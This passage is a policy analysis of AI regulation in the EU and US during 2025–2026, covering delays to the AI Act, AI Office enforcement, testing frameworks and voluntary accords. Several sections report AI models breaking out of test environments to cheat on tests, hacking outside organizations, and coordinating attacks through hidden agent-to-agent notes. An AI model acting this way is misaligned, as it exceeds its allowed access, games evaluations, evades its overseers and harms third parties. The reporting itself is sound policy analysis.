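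Under the framework, states could keep general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers, decide where data centres may be built, and set rules for their own use of AI. Federal law would require services that children are likely to use to have age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

There is a good case for national rules on frontier models, because a model trained in California is used, and could cause harm, in every state. But the framework would have removed the California and New York duties without replacing them with similar ones. It recommended that Congress ensure national security agencies had the technical skill to understand frontier models and could plan for the risks in consultation with developers. It did not propose requiring developers to test models, publish safety plans or report incidents, and it recommended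 against any new federal body to write AI rules.

Critics of pre-emption could therefore accept the argument for a single standard but reject this one. By the end of May 2026, Congress had not enacted the framework, and California's law remained in force.

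## Competitiveness and delayed rules in the EU and its member states, 2025 and 2026

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi published *The future of European competitiveness*, which the Commission had requested. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, estimated that Europe needed to invest an extra €750 billion to €800 billion a year, and noted that about 70% of the main general AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. He also complained that the EU had around 100 technology laws, and warned that the AI Act and data protection law overlapped. He focused mainly on what these rules cost companies and said much less about the harm they might prevent.

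European leaders took up the complaint quickly. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement, they asked the EU institutions in October 2024 to act on the report, and in November called for a "simplification revolution". By mid-2026 the Commission had proposed ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once, on subjects from farming to defence. The AI Act was therefore one of many laws the EU was trying to simplify.

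### The Paris summit and the investment plans

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 followed those at Bletchley and Seoul, but investment dominated it. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion across Europe. Of this, €20 billion is for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

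Safety had a small place at the Paris summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes presentations on security threats and companies' safety frameworks, which were held off site in hotels around the city. In a back room, delegates discussed the international scientific report on AI safety that the Bletchley summit had initiated.

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that the British government objected because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security. The criticism was fair, since the statement set no test or limit for any model.

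In the same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people harmed by an AI system to obtain evidence from its maker. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the maker's fault had caused the system's harmful output. A separate law on defective products now covers software, but it deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program.

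InvestAI had no separate budget for safety. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 set out how the Commission would use the money: up to five gigafactories, triple the data centre capacity within five to seven years, and more data and training. The plan's main contribution to safety was a help desk for companies complying with the AI Act. The Commission also asked companies where uncertainty about the Act was holding them back, which prepared the way for the amendments later that year.

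Under the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the Commission directed about €1 billion towards increasing the use of AI in industry and public services. In 2024 only 13.5% of EU companies with ten or more staff used AI. The Commission wanted organizations to think "AI first", which meant considering AI in every strategic decision while weighing its benefits and risks. It also promised guidelines on the high-risk rules. Helping companies to comply is useful safety work, but neither plan offered testers or safety researchers nearly as much as it offered builders and users.

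### The Digital Omnibus proposal

Pressure to delay the high-risk rules grew through 2025. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In September Draghi proposed pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood, although he thought the first prohibitions had caused no major problems. On 18 November France and Germany jointly asked for a 12-month delay, and the Commission published its Digital Omnibus the next day.

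The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards help companies turn legal requirements into everyday procedures. A maker that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. European standards bodies were due to finish the standards in 2025 but were far behind.

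The Commission therefore proposed a flexible start date. The rules would apply to the uses listed in the Act six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and to products 12 months after. Without that confirmation, they would apply to the listed uses from December 2027 and to products from August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay did not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

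Other proposed changes had little to do with late standards. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood the AI they used, and governments would encourage training instead. Mid-sized companies would get some of the concessions the Act gave small ones. A maker that decided its listed system posed no significant risk would no longer have to register it in the EU database.

The change to registration would have weakened an already weak check. If the maker of a hiring program wrongly concluded that the program was exempt, a regulator could have found it in the database and asked why, but without an entry the regulator might never have learned that it existed. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026, and the Council restored the registration duty in its version of the text.

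### What the EU adopted in 2026

In March 2026, Parliament replaced the flexible start with fixed dates to make the law more predictable, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It approved this position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. In the final vote in June, support fell to 423 and abstentions rose to 174, while opposition barely grew. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744. This was nine days before the original deadline for the high-risk rules.

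| Rule | Original start | Commission's proposal | Start under the new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
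| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images without consent | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 for products. Parliament and the Council gave companies two months less to comply with the rules on marking AI content than the Commission had proposed, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. They added the ban after a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. National governments also got another year, until August 2027, to set up "sandboxes" where companies can try out AI under a regulator's supervision.

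Some of the changes affect what companies must do, as well as when. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. If a factory robot uses AI to stop when a worker comes near, its maker will follow the EU's machinery law, and the Commission can add AI requirements to that law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but workers will get equivalent protection only if the Commission writes those requirements in time. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can limit the Act where other laws already have similar AI rules.

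Parliament and the Council also narrowed the term "safety component". Software that only shortens the wait for a lift will not automatically be high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody, but software that controls the lift's brakes still will be. The changes also let makers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Under the original Act, only makers of high-risk systems could do so.

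Parliament's two lead negotiators described the result differently. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, quotes the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari as saying "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". She wanted it to be easier to build technology companies in Europe and keep them there. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group, said the aim was to provide legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

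In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider digital package, which also covered data protection, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their description fits the data protection proposals better than the AI changes, most of which are delays. But they had a good point about who the delays would harm, since a job applicant whom a biased program rejects in 2027 gets no benefit from better standards in 2028.

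The lack of finished standards is still a serious argument for delay. Without them, a small maker of hiring software would have to guess how large a gap between men and women was acceptable, and could be fined if it guessed wrong. But the Commission could have addressed this more narrowly. For example, it could have kept the original date for record-keeping and human oversight, since companies can keep logs without a finished standard, and suspended fines for the other requirements.

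### The AI Office starts work

The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and national authorities, and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the Office on testing. The Office also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

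The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, a number reported in Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about testing, risks, incidents and security. Mätzler, whose company represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative before August and now expected companies to have their documents ready.

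Two accidents in the summer of 2026 made these questions more urgent. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stan, they did it to cheat on the test. In the other accident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing.

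Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One of the questions is whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

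Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these accidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape. The exemption is a weaker defence if the model is already on sale in the EU, because its developer must also reduce systemic risks that come from development. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, so the strength of that defence could depend heavily on the model's release date.

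A request for information is much weaker than a fine or an order to withdraw a model, but it is more than any earlier European measure achieved, since the 2019 ethics guidelines gave nobody the right to an answer. The main doubt is whether the Office has enough staff to check the answers. Lawfare cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 staff should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement. By late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

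### European advice on testing

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was preparing a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* collected advice from people who had worked on the European and British approaches, including Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp and has advised both the EU and Britain.

Canal recommended starting from a specific threat, such as a biological weapon. Researchers first use historical data to estimate how often such attacks happen and what makes them fail. They then measure how much a model improves an attacker's chances. For example, if 10 out of 100 biology students can plan a dangerous procedure correctly with a search engine and 25 out of 100 can do it with the model, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. A regulator can then judge whether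 that increase is serious, which it could not do from a general score on a biology exam.

The other advice was to have several independent bodies check the results, to base limits on peer-reviewed science, and to publish the methods. This advice is sound, but peer review can take longer than the few months between one model and the next, and developers can use published methods to train their models for the tests. Europe also has trouble keeping its experts. Canal said that British government testers had sometimes left for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less.

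### Measures in France, Spain, Italy and Germany

National governments run most of the AI Act's enforcement and have also added their own institutions and laws. In January 2025 France announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. It is a partnership of existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory. This let it start quickly with experienced staff. But it has no separate legal status and cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it resembles the UK institute more than the AI Office.

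Spain created a separate agency, AESIA, which began work in 2024 and was the first of its kind in the EU. It helped run a sandbox in which companies tried to apply the high-risk rules to real products, and in December 2025 it published 16 practical guides based on the results. The guides show that companies could start preparing before the official standards arrived, which weakens the case for delaying every high-risk duty.

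Italy passed the first general national AI law in the EU in September 2025. Under Law 132, doctors and judges must make the final decisions when they use AI, and employers that use AI must tell their workers. Spreading a harmful deepfake of someone without their consent is punishable by one to five years in prison. The law provides for up to €1 billion of investment in AI, cybersecurity and related technology companies. Most of its safety rules concern how people use AI, and it leaves the testing of advanced models to the EU.

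Germany has leaned furthest towards industry. The government's High-Tech Agenda of July 2025 set a goal of generating 10% of economic output with AI by 2030. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted lighter rules for industrial AI, and the new treatment of machinery suits German manufacturers. Germany was also among the countries asking for more time, although its advisers had proposed live monitoring of dangerous systems in 2019. It missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its national supervisors. In February 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to give most of the supervisory work to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy.

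### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron hosted another meeting on AI in Paris on 9 November 2026, this time mainly about safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first signatories, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omitted Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the earlier list.

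The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive test results in a public repository, using a standard format so that people could compare them. They also want faster warnings about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to have mechanisms to shut down a model, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise is the most useful part of the Call because it covers the period before release, where the AI Act is least clear and where the summer's accidents happened.

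Their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that allows little testing now could continue to do so. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk, and they appointed nobody to check that companies keep their word. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies had at least promised to set their own limits.

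Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought the Call was too weak. She also notes that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only three of the EU's 27 member states were on either list. A common testing framework without Google would leave out one of the largest developers, though Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has stricter duties under the AI Act than the Call would have given it.

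### More than a new timetable

The delay in the Digital Omnibus has a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on sale before the start date only if its maker later changes the design significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new law clarifies this exemption, which now depends on whether at least one unit was on the market in time. A company could sell one copy of a hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without following those rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

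The exemption will matter more for a scanner or a lift that stays the same for a decade than for software that changes often, because a major redesign ends it. Delaying the start date by a year or more increased the number of systems of both kinds that may never have to comply.

The EU has therefore moved towards a development-first approach, in substance as well as timing. When its duties risked slowing companies down, it postponed most of them, removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and abandoned the liability proposal. But it kept its prohibitions, added new ones and began enforcing its rules on the most capable models in the month it had planned. The United States, by contrast, had dropped its reporting duty for such models.

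European leaders still want both to control AI and to compete in it. In September 2026 the Commission president wanted to control how fast frontier models advance, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported that the groups agreed in early December to work together to "win the AI race". Leaders will have to weigh these aims again over the high-risk rules before December 2027. Because Parliament insisted on fixed dates, late standards can no longer delay the rules by themselves, and a further delay would need another law.

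## Voluntary testing of frontier models in the United States since June 2026

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that required nothing of frontier developers before they released a model. Less than three months later, Trump signed an order on testing models before release, mainly because new models had become good at finding flaws in software. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an entire attack on a simulated company network by itself. The same skill would help an intruder break into the network of a bank or hospital.

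Trump was due to sign a fuller draft of the executive order on 21 May but declined hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. He signed a reduced version on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the signed order asked developers for about a month of access to a new model before its release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

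That summer, three American companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. The White House responded in September by asking the companies for further promises.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to set up a testing system. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the work.

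They first had to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber tasks, and then set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify.

Suppose a company plans to release a new model to a few banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public some weeks later. It can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If the NSA decides that it does, the company can give officials access from 1 September. The 30-day period ends when these "trusted partners" get the model, so the government could see it well before the public does. Officials must keep the model confidential, protect it from theft and respect the company's intellectual property.

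The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to let organizations that run critical infrastructure use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have a similar tool. This is a good use of a month, because a bank that learns of a flaw on the day of a model's release has to repair it before criminals with access to the model exploit it.

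The arrangement is voluntary. A final clause states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to that section, so officials keep their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The rest of the order deals mostly with defending computer networks. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury had to work with industry to form a clearinghouse that would confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

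These tasks came with no new funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

### Comparison with the order revoked in 2025

Executive Order 14110, from the Biden White House, filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and covered many subjects besides frontier models. Trump's order fills three. On frontier models, they differ as follows:

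| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations, until Commerce set its own conditions | Above a classified level of cyber ability |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who decides | The developer could compare its model with a published number | The director of the NSA |
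| What developers do | Report their plans, security and test results | Offer access for up to 30 days, if they wish |
| Who tests the model | The developer | The government |
| Penalty for refusing | A fine of up to $10,000, or up to a year in prison | None |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The new order improves on the old one in two ways. Access to a model gives officials better evidence than a developer's report, because they can run their own tests and investigate unexpected results. A threshold based on a model's abilities also tracks danger more closely than one based on compute.

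Models qualify for this testing based only on their cyber ability. A model that could guide a biology student through making a pathogen, or that had learned to deceive its testers, would not qualify if it were mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service described this focus as part of a shift from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security. Developers could still let the US testing centre check for biological risks under its separate voluntary agreements.

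The new order also did not restore the reporting duty. If a company does not take part in the voluntary testing, officials may not learn about its model until the public does.

The administration presented the order as a continuation of its earlier policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order after the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and the moves against state laws. The law firm Linklaters also considered the order friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts. Even so, the government now wanted to see frontier models before release, although it had recently dropped all federal reporting by their developers.

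### The memorandum for security agencies

On 5 June Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers how defence and intelligence agencies use AI. Its main aim is to speed up their adoption of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies are to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

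As a control measure, the memorandum also requires any AI system that these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law. These requirements are sensible for a program that might help to choose military targets, though their effect depends largely on who tests for them and how strictly. The duty falls on the agencies and covers only the systems they adopt, not models that companies sell to other customers.

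NSPM-11 also directs the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI technology. The help could include joint testing and warnings about threats. This protection matters for safety as well as security, because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards.

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

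At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic had released Fable 5, the first public version of its Mythos class of models, earlier that week.

The department used export control law, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so the letter could apply to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company switched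 off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

The Irish Times traced the order to researchers at Amazon, who had reported a possible way to bypass Fable's safeguards that could reveal weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. In a statement quoted by Defense One (2026), the company wrote that the method was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It added that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same and that defenders used this ability every day.

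If Anthropic was right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model, and deprived defenders of a useful tool. Officials may have known of a more serious problem, but outsiders could not judge because the government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted. Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that House members from both parties had written to the administration on 18 June to ask why it had acted and whether other companies should expect similar treatment.

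The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The two models had been unavailable for up to 18 days.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argued that the government had created the licensing regime that Trump had just ruled out. It was not strictly a licensing regime, because a licence is permission required before a release and Anthropic had released Fable 5 without any, but the practical effect is similar. A company that could lose its best product in 90 minutes, for reasons it may not learn, has a strong incentive to get officials' approval before a release, even if the review is formally optional.

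Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. The suspension shows that the United States had a way to stop a frontier model in 2026. The EU's AI Office can also have a model withdrawn, but it acts under a law that sets out developers' duties in advance, and the developer can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice. The United States had no published standard for when a model was dangerous enough to suspend, so other developers could not tell what to avoid.

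### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed this but would not describe the contents. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others discussed the framework at the White House, and the companies there agreed to it.

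The administration decided not to publish it. What outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people, whose accounts Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected:

- The framework covers closed models, meaning those that users cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk. One person who knew about the briefing said that neither condition had a clear definition.
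- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close as possible to the version they will release.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees have limited use of it.

If the report is accurate, a company that takes part accepts some limits on its own use of a new model during the review. This could be the most valuable provision, because companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before selling it, and most earlier rules ignored that period. The benefit is small, though, if the company has already used the model freely for three months.

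Excluding models that anyone can download is harder to defend. Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall them once people have copied them, whereas closed models with unexpected skills can be switched off, as Anthropic's were. One argument for the exclusion is that Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would not volunteer, but this does not cover the American companies that also release open models.

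Smaller developers feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and that the large companies involved were shaping rules for everyone else. Trusted partners also get an advantage, since a bank that can repair its software a month early is safer than a rival that cannot. Nobody outside the process can check whether officials choose partners based on need or influence.

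The advocacy group ARI called the framework the "rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public" and objected that only technology companies could read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, predicted a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. ARI and Thierer want different amounts of regulation, but neither could see what the government had decided.

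### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public in July. At a security conference in August, two OpenAI researchers traced its origins to early May. Agents running on an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. Nolan reported that the notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents exchanged partly finished attacks and divided up the work.

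Anthropic and Meta had simpler accidents. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during a test because Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured the test environment. The model then found a weakness in another company's service, broke in and made changes. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a secure environment. That distinction is fair, but it does not lessen the effect on the other company.

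The OpenAI case shows a gap in the August framework. Officials see a model shortly before release, but these agents began to coordinate while the company was still testing an unreleased model. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. It would also have tested mainly how well the model could hack for a user, rather than whether it would hack unasked.

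### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which had made voluntary commitments to Biden in 2023, did not sign.

Signatories that train or deploy frontier models should have "four layers of controls and auditing":

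1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies also ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
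4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. In the Meta accident, the first layer would be the block on internet access and an alarm if the model got around it. The internal team would try out the block before the test began. The auditor would examine how often such checks took place, and the board committee would ask why one had failed.

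This is a good structure for catching careless mistakes. The first layer also includes alignment, which the June order leaves out, and covers training as well as release. But financial auditors follow detailed public standards and can face legal penalties for a false report. AI auditors have no equivalent standards, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to write some. AI auditors may also lack independence, since the company will usually choose and pay its auditor. The Meta accident began with a mistake by an outside testing company, so outside testers need checking as well.

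Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord creates no legal duty. More than a month later, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A company could therefore leave out the third layer for a year without any official noticing.

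Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with both views, as it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had something like the second layer, and it failed because the people in charge did not act on the warnings. The accord's independent board committee is meant to address this problem, but it will help only if its members are willing to delay a product.

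Trump signed another order that day telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers normally use "super intelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. An official document may now use the same term for a spam filter and for a machine that nobody could control, which makes it harder to tell which risks the government means.

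### The testing centre in late 2026

Because of the change of vocabulary, the US testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in under three and a half years. It is still part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News.

The department hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute, NIST, has since been acting director. The centre has also lost other staff and stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began to ask why. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer valued its work.

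Executive Order 14409 also reduced the centre's importance. Biden's 2024 memorandum had made it the main point of contact for developers on voluntary testing, but Trump's order does not mention it. The framework's designers had to consult NIST's director, among other officials, but the director is not one of the officials who advise the NSA on whether a model qualifies.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen at once. Published results would help outside researchers see whether the centre reported bad news about American models as readily as about foreign ones.

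### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he wrote that its job is to coordinate the government's efforts so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests.

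Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the financial markets regulator, leads the Super Intelligence Force. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, names three vice chairs: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The vice president and the secretaries of defence and the treasury are also members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside advisers. The group is politically influential, but none of the people named is an AI researcher.

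The task force's charter requires it to plan for AI-enabled threats to society while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that it would report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. The report will cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. It will also recommend how agencies can respond better with their existing powers, so it seems unlikely to propose new ones.

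In a November statement to the Associated Press, the White House said Trump had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks. This may be part of the same work or a second report, which matters a little because scientists outside government might give more space to loss of control than a task force whose first aim is to stay ahead.

In September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown so that developers could evaluate new models properly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Clayton said that no American should think a slowdown is a good strategy and that "the risk of not being first is high".

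### Should the tests be voluntary and secret?

There are good reasons to classify the tests themselves. Detailed questions about how to break into a power station would help an attacker, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on questions they had seen. The NSA also knows about attack methods that universities and companies do not. A voluntary system was also quick to set up. Officials designed it in two months and can change the threshold without a new law, whereas the EU still had its 2024 compute threshold in November 2026.

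These reasons do not justify keeping the whole framework secret. The June order requires a classified benchmarking process but does not say that the voluntary framework must be classified. The government could publish the types of model it covers, how officials choose trusted partners and how many models they have reviewed, without revealing any test questions. The Associated Press compared the testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. A hospital that depends on a frontier model, by contrast, cannot find out whether anyone has tested it.

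The NSA is a convenient choice, but it has a conflict of interest. Part of its job is to exploit weaknesses in foreign computers, so it may want to keep some of the flaws that a new model finds instead of having them fixed. The clearinghouse under the Treasury and CISA reduces this conflict by giving other officials a say, but doesn't remove it. The Congressional Research Service also warned that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems creates an attractive target for spies.

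The service identified three ways the system could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. The reported exclusion of open models suggests that the definition is already too narrow. A fourth weakness is that the order does not specify what happens after a bad result. Officials can ask the developer to wait. If it refuses, they must either allow the release or use a tool such as export controls, which they imposed on Anthropic without giving public reasons.

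Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called the June order an important step in the right direction. But he told reporters that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that the government needed the power to block models with unacceptable national security risks, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. The events of June strengthen his argument. The government has shown that it will stop a model if it is worried enough, so the main open question is whether it does so under published rules, with evidence and a right of appeal. Such rules would benefit companies as well as the public.

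### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would replace part of the voluntary system with law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft, on which its sponsors are still collecting comments. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would set out how developers disclose and assess risks and provide for security testing of frontier models.

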